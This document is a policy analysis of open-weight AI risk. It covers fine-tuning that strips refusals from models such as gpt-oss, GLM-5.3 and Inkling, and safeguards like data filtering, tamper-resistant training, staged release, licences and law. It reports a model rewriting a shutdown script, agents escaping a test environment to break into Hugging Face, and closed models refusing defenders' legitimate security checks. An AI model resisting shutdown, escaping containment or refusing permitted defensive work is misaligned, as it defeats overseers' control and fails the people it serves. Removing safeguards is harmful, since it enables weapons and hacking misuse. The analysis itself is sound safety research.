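Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives a slightly different figure for the first test, with gpt-oss 1.2 points below o3. Zhang may be describing a different version of the model, but the two models score nearly the same either way. On four further tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

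The two changes are easy to confuse on the test with long answers. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the modified version beat the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the web browser and the loss of refusals, rather than to expertise gained in training. The model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, where refusals had not been the problem, even after training on examples made for that purpose.

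Hacking ability improved even less. Training had no refusals to remove, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. The trained model did slightly better on professional-level exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error and it remained below o3. The researchers also tested it in five simulated networks, where an attacker has to complete a long series of steps. Without hints, every model tested, including o3, scored zero. The modified model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early. Other methods of improving it added at most four percentage points.

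Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

The study probably didn't find the true maximum. Its training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. The researchers did not try further pretraining on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, and a better-organised system of agents might have achieved more. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for steps in a dangerous project, and a good score on them doesn't mean a novice could complete the project. However, the researchers gave the other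 open models no comparable training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. OpenAI was also judging its own release, though it published the method and many results, which outsiders can criticise.

### The Inkling study

Thinking Machines Lab followed OpenAI's example with Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, but its published account is much shorter. The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reported that these versions gave no new help in these fields and were comparable to existing open-weight models.

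| | gpt-oss, 2025 | Inkling, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | Yes | Yes |
| Further training in dangerous fields | Yes, in biology and hacking | None reported |
| Comparison with a named closed model | o3 | None reported |
| Scores published | Yes | No |
| Conclusion | Small possible addition in biology | No likely material addition |

Thinking Machines Lab describes its study as an attempt to find worst-case capabilities, but the reported training only removed refusals. The result shows what someone could do with Inkling's existing abilities, but not what a team with good data and a million dollars could add. FAR.AI, an outside safety research organisation, helped by looking for dangerous capabilities before the release, and found none that would meaningfully add to what existing open models offered. This makes the main conclusion more credible, but without scores nobody else can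 check how close the comparison was.

### How much post-training can add

GLM-5.3 is strong evidence that further training can do a lot for a model that is already well trained, though the hacking results for gpt-oss might suggest otherwise. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai built the model from the same base as GLM-5.2, with much more post-training and no new pretraining. The post-training included practice at finding security flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

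Anthropic tested both versions on 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program through a flaw in its memory handling. Vonk reports that GLM-5.2 solved none, GLM-5.3 solved 4 percent, and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders, solved 6 percent. In a larger test, the models had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into complete attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference of 1.5 percentage points that chance alone could easily produce. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

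Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with a newer, stronger closed model and found a larger gap. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop attacks from real flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 78.0, Baptista and Chen reported. In a separate six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly caught up with the closed model of April 2026, but not with its successor, Mythos 5.

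A criminal group couldn't easily repeat Z.ai's work. Z.ai is a large developer with its own training environments, and GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, more than six times as many as gpt-oss-120b. But the case shows that further training can take a strong base model from zero to a small success rate on a dangerous task. The failure to improve gpt-oss is weak evidence of what the same effort would achieve with a larger model and better data.

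### The argument that cheaper fine-tuning raises hazard

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, made the general case before any of these tests. They use the example of small groups without state support that want to carry out a chemical attack. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Such groups exist, and what they hope to gain from an attack doesn't depend on AI.
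2. A suitably fine-tuned model could make an attack easier by coaching the attackers.
3. Cheaper fine-tuning puts such a model within reach of more groups.
4. Cheaper fine-tuning also helps defenders, but not enough to cancel the attackers' gain.
5. The net cost of an attack therefore falls, and more groups will find one worthwhile.

A group attacks if its expected benefit B is greater than its cost C. If cheaper fine-tuning lowers that cost by a and better defences raise it by d, the group attacks if B > C − a + d. The number of groups that attack can rise only if a is greater than d. In that case, it rises if some groups' expected benefit was just below their cost, even if others still don't attack.

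For the second step, Chan and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Some of its attacks failed because of small mistakes in method, so even a model that fills only minor gaps in knowledge could matter. They concede that the models of 2023 did not seem to help with chemical weapons and that their argument applies better to later ones. They also cite the view that the main obstacle in biology is testing whether an agent spreads, which is far harder than making it.

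The difficulty of the third step depends on whether the group wants to remove safeguards or add abilities. Chan and colleagues expected removing safeguards to be extremely cheap and not to require rare data, and later evidence supports this. They were much less certain about adding abilities. Plenty of free software and tutorials exist for fine-tuning, but the data may be secret or exist only as unwritten practical experience, and cheaper computing doesn't help a group that lacks suitable data.

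Chan and colleagues' support for the fourth step is plausible for chemical weapons. States deter attackers by identifying and punishing them, but identification often fails because there are no sensors in the right place, and punishment fails when the attackers are in another country. Cheaper fine-tuning fixes neither problem. This reasoning is weaker for hacking, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and repair it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity is very uncertain.

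Their conclusion also covers only hazard, meaning how severe and common the sources of harm are. They treat risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so risk can fall even as hazard rises if people become better protected. They also worry that if many groups can pool their computers or combine their fine-tuned models, there may be more capable models than anyone can test for danger.

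They answer an obvious objection, that falling training costs will eventually give everyone these abilities anyway. If GPT-4 cost $100 million and the price halved every nine months, it would take about 12 years to reach $1,000. At the faster rate of sixfold a year estimated by Ho and colleagues, the same fall takes

ln(100,000) / ln(6) ≈ 6.4 years.

Halving the time weakens the reply, but it still holds because six years is long enough to prepare defences. Releasing a model's weights removes that preparation time for that model.

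### The marginal-risk reply

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues objected that arguments of this kind often attribute the whole danger of a task to open models. The relevant measure is marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what already exists with search engines, closed models and older open ones. Their framework involves identifying the threat, how serious it was without open models, which defences already exist, what evidence there is of an increase, how easily society could defend against that increase, and which assumptions the analysis relies on. They found that most existing studies of misuse had not covered all six points.

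An open model that writes better phishing emails may add little risk, because criminals could already write convincing ones and most of the protection comes from spam filters, browsers and operating systems. The framework therefore gives a low estimate for phishing, but it gives a high one for abuse imagery. Earlier image editing required far more skill and time, and while the operators of closed services can block requests and report offenders, no filter stops an offender who makes images offline.

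OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both relied on marginal risk when they decided to release their models. Their reasoning is sound for a model that is no better than one people can already download, because withholding it would hardly hinder an attacker. It applies less well to GLM-5.3, which added a good deal to what earlier open-weight models could do. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the US and UK institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks in July, it never managed to run code of its choice, the most severe outcome. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off.

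The baseline is hard to agree on, as Zhang points out, and it moves with every release. If each new open model scores 3 points more than the last on a test of dangerous ability, every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, yet after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in their own paper and recommended considering absolute risk as well. Later results suggest that they were right. In their simulated networks in 2025, every model scored zero without hints. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that by mid-2026, in a different and fairly long simulation, GLM-5.2 got as far as a leading closed model of late 2025, stalling after about 11 of 32 steps. The simulation had no active defenders, so it was easier than attacking a well-protected company. A full run cost an estimated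 $46, compared with about $85 for the closed model.

### Gains to defenders

Open weights also help people defend computers, sometimes when closed models can't. A safeguard that can't tell defenders from attackers can leave defenders without help. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Closed models failed to help Hugging Face's defenders, who used the open GLM-5.2 instead. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol similarly refused a team's requests to check its own software for weaknesses.

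Finding flaws is also useful on a larger scale. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. But most of this benefit doesn't require open weights. Anthropic gave selected defenders restricted access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

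How much defenders gain depends on how quickly they act. Finding a flaw protects nobody until a programmer fixes it and users install the fix, and old equipment may never get one. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works. For well-maintained software, an open model may well do more good than harm after a few months, but a hospital with ten-year-old machines is in a much worse position.

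### Well-resourced actors and shared copies

Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Z.ai has an interest in this view, since it releases such models, but much of the reasoning is correct. A lone novice is not going to repeat Z.ai's post-training or OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. 4o4-ai attributes to Lambert the related point that weights don't reproduce a model's real-world performance without the computers and software around it.

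The difficulty is that only one person has to do the modifying. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this themselves: a professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download it. If the change costs F, n people use the modified copy and each spends c on running it, the cost per user is

F / n + c.

Spread over a thousand users, the $1,200 given for modifying GLM-5.3 comes to $1.20 each. People do share modified models, usually for free, and Hugging Face has thousands of them. The remaining cost, c, is moderate because GLM-5.3 is smaller than Inkling and, at 4 bits, fits on the same rented server, which costs about $37 an hour.

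Added abilities are less likely to spread in this way. A team that spends a million dollars training a model to attack banks has good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would help rivals and alert the banks. A government would have even more reason. Secrecy can fail, as when Meta's LLaMA leaked. Offenders who trained image models on pictures of real victims did share them freely, but that training was cheap.

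Tse and colleagues' view therefore holds fairly well for adding expensive new abilities but poorly for removing refusals. If a released model can already do something dangerous, its size prevents misuse only by people who can't rent or set up a server, and only until a comparable model can run on a gaming graphics card.

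## Attempts to limit modification after release

A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, so it has to build any technical barrier to modification into the weights before release. After that, only licences, laws and hosting sites can restrict what people do, and none of these changes the model itself.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Technical defences can at most make harmful fine-tuning slow, expensive or difficult. Researchers often measure a defence's strength by the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands.

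### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material, whereas a refusal only hides an ability the model already has. The best-known public test is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in August 2025. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying how they filtered out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

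The main filter had two stages. A simple program first searched every document for terms from a long list of specialist vocabulary, and most documents passed. A small language model then classified each of the rest as either dangerous or merely sharing words with dangerous texts, as a hospital's hygiene manual might. The second stage used far more compute per document, so running it on only the remaining documents kept the total down. Casper and colleagues put that total at less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the model.

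For a larger model the share would probably be smaller still, because the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model that learns from it. By the 6 × N × D rule, training one of these models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Filtering therefore took at most 2.3 × 10^20, or about 4.1 × 10^8 per token. At that rate, filtering Inkling's 45 trillion tokens would take

(45 × 10^12) × (4.1 × 10^8) ≈ 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP,

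which is under 0.2 percent of its pretraining. On the assumptions that gave $21 million for the whole run, this comes to about $35,000. Images and audio would need filters of their own, and a larger model may learn from traces of dangerous material that a small one would miss, so the true cost could be higher. It would still be a minor item in the budget.

The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. It was also hard to teach them the missing material afterwards. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times more than earlier defences had withstood.

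That much fine-tuning is nevertheless cheap. For a model of this size it takes

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP,

or almost nine hours on one H100, for about $24. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. The text itself may be the greater obstacle, since 300 million tokens would fill 2,000 long novels, and little of what is dangerous in biology is freely available in that quantity. Whether collecting it would stop a determined group is still an open question.

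### Where filtering works

The results depend heavily on what the developer tries to filter out. Casper and colleagues reviewed the evidence so far:

| Target of the filter | Does the safeguard last? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge from a whole scientific or engineering field | Often, in the tests so far |
| A narrow scientific topic | No |
| Toxic language, or compliance with harmful requests | No |
| Hacking | Unclear |

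A likely reason is that some changes require a model to relearn more than others. A few examples are enough to train it to be rude or to comply with requests. It can also relearn a narrow topic quickly because its training covered related topics in detail, but learning an entire missing field takes far more text.

Hacking knowledge is hard to filter out because programmers need much of the same knowledge to repair a flaw as intruders need to exploit it. A filter strict enough to stop intruders could leave a model that writes insecure code. This difficulty matters because hacking is also the field in which open-weight models have recently improved most.

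Thinking Machines Lab suggests that dangerous knowledge in biology consists largely of specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. If so, a developer could leave those documents out of the training data without harming the model's general intelligence. The company presents this as a hypothesis and concedes that a capable enough model might reconstruct the omitted information.

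Filtering also works only if the filter identifies harmful text accurately. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case in which filtering had little effect, but they can't say why, because model cards rarely report how much data the developer removed. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents. Web text comes in hundreds of languages, which makes filters more likely to miss harmful documents and to remove harmless ones. A developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a training run, and would then have to train the model again.

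The largest gap in filtering is that a user can supply the missing information later. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when its input included a textbook or paper with the answer. Many models now search the web by themselves, so their input commonly includes outside documents. A model trained without material on a field may search it badly, as a layperson would, but nobody had tested this with large models when Casper and colleagues wrote.

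Filtering also does not affect models that are already public. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon can choose among all the open-weight models of similar strength, and will get the most help from the one whose developer filtered least. A developer's filtering therefore reduces the danger only if its own model would otherwise have been the most useful choice.

### Tamper-resistant training

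If the model has already learned something dangerous, the developer can try to make it hard to bring out again. Ordinary safety training looks only at how the model behaves now. Tamper-resistant training also looks at how it would behave after someone else had fine-tuned it. In one common form, the training program copies the model, simulates harmful fine-tuning on the copy, and measures how well the copy then does the harmful task. It adjusts the original weights to make that result worse. If w stands for the weights and A(w) for the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, the program looks for the w that minimises

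E_useful(w) − λ × E_harmful(A(w)),

where each E is the model's error on a set of tasks and λ sets how much the second term counts. The developer wants a low error on useful tasks now and a high error on harmful tasks after tampering. Every training step includes a small fine-tuning run, which makes the method expensive. It also prepares the model only for the kinds of tampering that the developer simulated.

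The reported results look inconsistent at first:

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning withstood | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals and "unlearning" of dangerous knowledge | Dozens of steps | Outside researchers |
| Defences against tampering, as first reported | Thousands or tens of thousands of examples | Often the defence's own designers |
| The best such defences, tested again | Several hundred steps | Outside researchers |
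| Filtered pretraining data | 10,000 steps | The filter's designers |

Casper and colleagues contrast the second row with the third and conclude that the defences are weaker than their designers report. Part of the difference may come from the units, since 10,000 examples in batches of 32 make only 313 steps. But outside testers have also broken defences that looked strong in the original papers, and small changes in the test can greatly change the result. The last row therefore deserves some caution too, especially as several of the same researchers, including O'Brien and Casper, worked on both papers.

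A defence that withstands several hundred steps of fine-tuning is not much of a barrier. When Inkling fine-tuned itself for its launch demonstration, 96 steps took less than half an hour. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so a developer who wants people to use the model has a reason not to adopt them.

Progress since then has been slow. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still listed tamper resistance as a central unsolved problem for open-weight models, and wrote that unlearning tends to obscure dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. A newer approach steers selected abilities into separate modules during pretraining and leaves those modules out of the public release. This offers the advantages of filtering while letting the developer keep a full-strength version for its own use, but researchers have shown it only on small models.

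Even a weak defence could be useful against accidents. The law firm that trains Inkling on its contracts isn't trying to remove the model's refusals, and its training might take only a few hundred steps. To keep the refusals from disappearing unnoticed, a safeguard would have to survive only that much training on ordinary contracts, which is probably easier than surviving training on text chosen to remove them.

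Cryptography offers stronger protection in principle. A developer could encrypt the published weights and retain the ability to prepare inputs for them, or tie a model to particular secure chips. But current methods for computing on encrypted data can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Inkling has tens of thousands of times as many. A model that runs only with the developer's permission also loses most of the advantages of open weights.

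### What developers report

Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different developer. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a dedicated section. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, after harmful fine-tuning. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute also listed no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open releases of DeepSeek, Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

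Most developers that described no defence probably had no effective one, since a company that did would have every reason to mention it, though some may do more than they write down. The incentives are poor because filtering and testing cost money, the benefits go mainly to the public, and a researcher who develops a new defence can expect somebody to break it. Practice has improved a little since 2025. Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling with its refusals removed and gave four outside organisations early access, and two Chinese developers have published rules for deciding which models to release.

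### Staged release

No technical defence lasts, so the decision to publish the weights matters more than any safeguard built into them. A developer can delay that decision and learn from how people use the model in the meantime. Thinking Machines Lab describes a path that starts with API access for a limited group and widens to monitored public access. A fine-tuning service such as Tinker can come next, followed by open weights if the evidence supports it.

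In a staged release, early access lets defenders repair their systems before attackers have the same model. Researchers vetted by the company can examine the weights under controlled conditions and find out how much tampering the safeguards can withstand. Monitored public access shows how people try to misuse the model.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then a wider group and API customers got access, and Z.ai released the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Its statement about the release is dated 14 August 2026, and the weights were public by early September. If the partners started around the date of the statement, they had about three weeks before the weights were public, which is long enough to find software flaws but often too short for everyone affected to install the fixes.

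Developers also learn less from a staged release about serious attackers than about careless ones. Someone who is planning a crime and knows the weights will be released has good reason to wait for them instead of using a service that keeps records. The monitored stages are therefore most useful if the developer is prepared to stop. Thinking Machines Lab says that its stages need not end in open weights, but in July it had not decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or stopping.

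### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers both downloadable weights and access to models through DeepSeek's website and API. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company evaluates the two separately. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that they also require separate approvals, so a model cleared for the website doesn't automatically qualify for download.

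DeepSeek sorts each model into one of three tiers by comparing it with other developers' models. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, since a model with ordinary overall scores can still lead in one dangerous field. The conditions below follow 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Tier | The model's ability in the field | Condition for publishing the weights |
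|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish after its usual evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against the company's "red lines", safeguards that preferably still work after release, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless the analysis documents a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines |

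Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek must also test the model in all four fields without the filters that protect its own service. People who download the weights get the model without these filters. ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. The model did so in 12 percent of cases with DeepSeek's filters on and in 40 percent with them off.

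The tiers partly address the problem of small additions to risk adding up to a large one. A model in L1 can't raise the highest level of dangerous ability among open models, because a stronger one is already public. Any release that does raise it falls into L2 or L3 and has to pass the stricter review. According to 程, DeepSeek also records a model's cumulative contribution to risk, not just its marginal one. But the reference point still rises whenever any developer releases something stronger, so a model that needs committee approval this month could be in L1 next month without becoming any safer.

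Outsiders will find it hard to check how strictly DeepSeek applies the rules. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes an ethics committee of at least seven people from the company's departments, including management, safety, law and product teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. But the policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed scores, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

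### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues, in the framework they wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai, ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for the model as released and for the versions that other people are likely to make from it. DeepSeek's tiers instead depend on how a model compares with others.

One proposed scheme divides models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, with normal documentation and some monitoring after release. A yellow model calls for a staged release, access for vetted users only, or a hosted service while the evaluation continues. The developer suspends the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after publication, hosting sites and potential victims must deal with the consequences.

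Four factors determine the zone: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can absorb the harm. Tse and colleagues deliberately give no formula for combining them. They argue that the same ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model than in a hosted one, because the operator of a hosted model can watch its users and step in. They also recommend testing a model again whenever its data, training method or tools change significantly.

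This standard is more demanding than a comparison with existing models, but it is also vaguer. Two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and each has a commercial interest in choosing the more lenient zone.

All such policies are voluntary, a weakness that *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) pointed out before either of these policies existed. If one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can still release a similar one with hardly any testing. The paper cites Meta, which released its Llama 4 weights without a public assessment against its own safety framework. A cautious developer can keep a dangerous ability from becoming downloadable only until a less cautious developer capable of building it releases the weights.

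### Licences

A licence states what the copyright holder allows people to do with the weights. Some open-weight licences restrict harmful uses, while others allow nearly everything.

| Licence | Example | Forbidden uses | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Inkling | None | Keep the notices and mark changed files |
| MIT | Most DeepSeek models | None | Keep the copyright notice |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2.5 | None | Very large commercial products must display the model's name |
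| Llama licence | Llama 3.1 | Military use, weapons, crime and others | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission |

A licence has the most effect on people whom the copyright holder can identify and sue. A company with customers and investors will read the terms before it builds a product, and its lawyers may reject a model over one unclear clause. Someone who runs a modified model at home under a false name leaves no evidence of a breach. If that person is planning an attack, they already risk prison, so the threat of a copyright case would not deter them. In many countries, it is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights, since an algorithm produced them.

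Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese researchers had used Meta's models for military purposes, although the licence forbade it. Tse and colleagues note that people who upload a modified model don't reliably include the original's restrictions on use, so the next user may never see them.

Restrictive terms can even hinder safety work, because honest researchers have to take legal risks seriously in a way that criminals don't. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers use legal language that impedes good-faith safety testing, and don't consistently promise not to take legal action against the researchers who do it.

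DeepSeek's choice of licence is in tension with its new policy. 程 reports that the company's licences and terms of use are supposed to cover the harms identified in the policy, but DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which doesn't limit use. Switching to a restrictive licence would burden commercial users and probably stop few attackers, though it would give the developer grounds to ask a hosting site to remove a harmful version.

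### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the danger of large-scale harm.

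In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission gave a number for this. As an indication, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. For Inkling, the line is at

(1.1 × 10^25) / 3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

That equals full training on another 15 trillion tokens and would cost about $7 million on the assumptions used for the original run. The law firm's LoRA job takes about 2.3 million times less. Other cases from earlier sections compare as follows:

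| Modification | Compute | Share of the original training | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's LoRA job on Inkling | 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 0.000015% | No |
| Basque training of Llama 2 70B (Latxa) | 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.2% | No |
| $1 million of H100 time spent on Inkling | 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 5% | No |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2 | About 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 300% | Yes |

Even if Cursor counted chip time and its chips did only a quarter as many operations per hour as in pretraining, its share would still be 75 percent.

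When a developer publishes too little for anyone to estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original counts as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and the estimate for Inkling is just over that level, with a wide margin of error. A user of Inkling doesn't need these fixed thresholds, because its published parameter and token counts are enough to estimate its compute.

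A modifier who passes the threshold has duties only for the modification. These include documenting the change, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the added training data, similar to the form Thinking Machines Lab filled in for Inkling. If the modified model has systemic risk, its provider must also notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. Openly licensed models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation duties.

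The rule is a sensible way to spare thousands of small businesses the paperwork meant for large developers, which is its main purpose, but it does little to prevent misuse. It judges a change by the compute used, and the most dangerous changes can take very little. The $1,200 given earlier for removing GLM-5.3's refusals pays for at most 4 × 10^20 FLOP, about one ten-thousandth of the threshold for a model like Inkling. Even a million dollars spent on adding abilities would fall well short. The one-third rule is only an indication, so the Commission could argue that a smaller change had significantly raised systemic risk, but it would first have to find the person responsible.

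A law can instead ban models made for a harmful purpose. A British bill introduced in 2025 would make it a crime to possess, make or supply an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence would cover a small adapter file trained on a handful of pictures as well as a model that cost millions. This approach works best for material that is itself illegal. A ban on models that don't refuse requests would be much harder to define, because they have legitimate uses.

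### How US state laws count fine-tuning

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages.

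It is less clear how the law applies to someone who starts from another company's weights. The law places its duties on a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the limit. On a natural reading, that person's own compute has to exceed 10^26, so modifying someone else's very large model using little compute doesn't count. Inkling would stay under the limit on either reading. Its pretraining comes to about a ninth of the limit, and adding as much training as Cursor gave Composer 2 would bring the total to only 2.9 × 10^25.

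An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt more directly with companies that modify models. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have kept its duties for derivative models. Critics feared that no company would publish weights on those terms, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to the later Californian law.

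If a model's original developer stays responsible after others modify it, the developer has a strong reason to make the model hard to misuse, but may have to answer for changes it can't see or prevent. If responsibility passes to whoever makes the change, it falls on those with the most control, but they are much harder to find, and a small anonymous group is unlikely to be able to pay for the damage.

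### What hosting sites can remove

A hosting site can delete a model, add a warning to it, or require users to identify themselves before they download it. Most people look for models on a few large sites, so removing a harmful version makes it harder to find and keeps it from users who wouldn't search elsewhere. Requiring approval before download is easy to get around because a single approved user can share the files, as happened with the first LLaMA model.

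Another difficulty is that models banned from one site can move to another. In 2025, 404 Media's Emanuel Maiberg reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models made to produce images of real people without their consent. Many had come from Civitai, another hosting site, which had banned such models under pressure from payment companies. Their makers had to move the files and find their audience again, but the ban didn't remove the models from circulation.

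Model-hosting sites have so many files that enforcing their rules is hard even when they want to. Casper and colleagues say that platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules. A tag can reveal such a model, but an uploader who wants to avoid attention can leave it out. The site would then have to run the model and test its answers, which takes a lot of computing power for large models.

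Software can also infer from a model's weights which original model it came from. This could help a site find all the descendants of a withdrawn model, or help a developer enforce its licence. Comparing two models takes little compute, but comparing each of Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories with 100 original models would take 327 million comparisons, and people upload new repositories every day. Existing methods also have trouble with merged models, which have more than one parent, and with distilled models, which share no weights with the teacher. Developers can mark their weights with a hidden signal, but ordinary modifications can make it undetectable.

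Few people own a server that can run the largest models, such as GLM-5.3 or Inkling, so companies that rent out chips can also help control their use. Tse and colleagues suggest that once the weights are public, distribution sites and the businesses that run the models have to take over identity checks and monitoring. A host that sells access to a modified model can monitor requests much as the original developer would. A company that only rents out machines usually doesn't know which weights its customers load, but it does know who paid for the server, and investigators can start from that.
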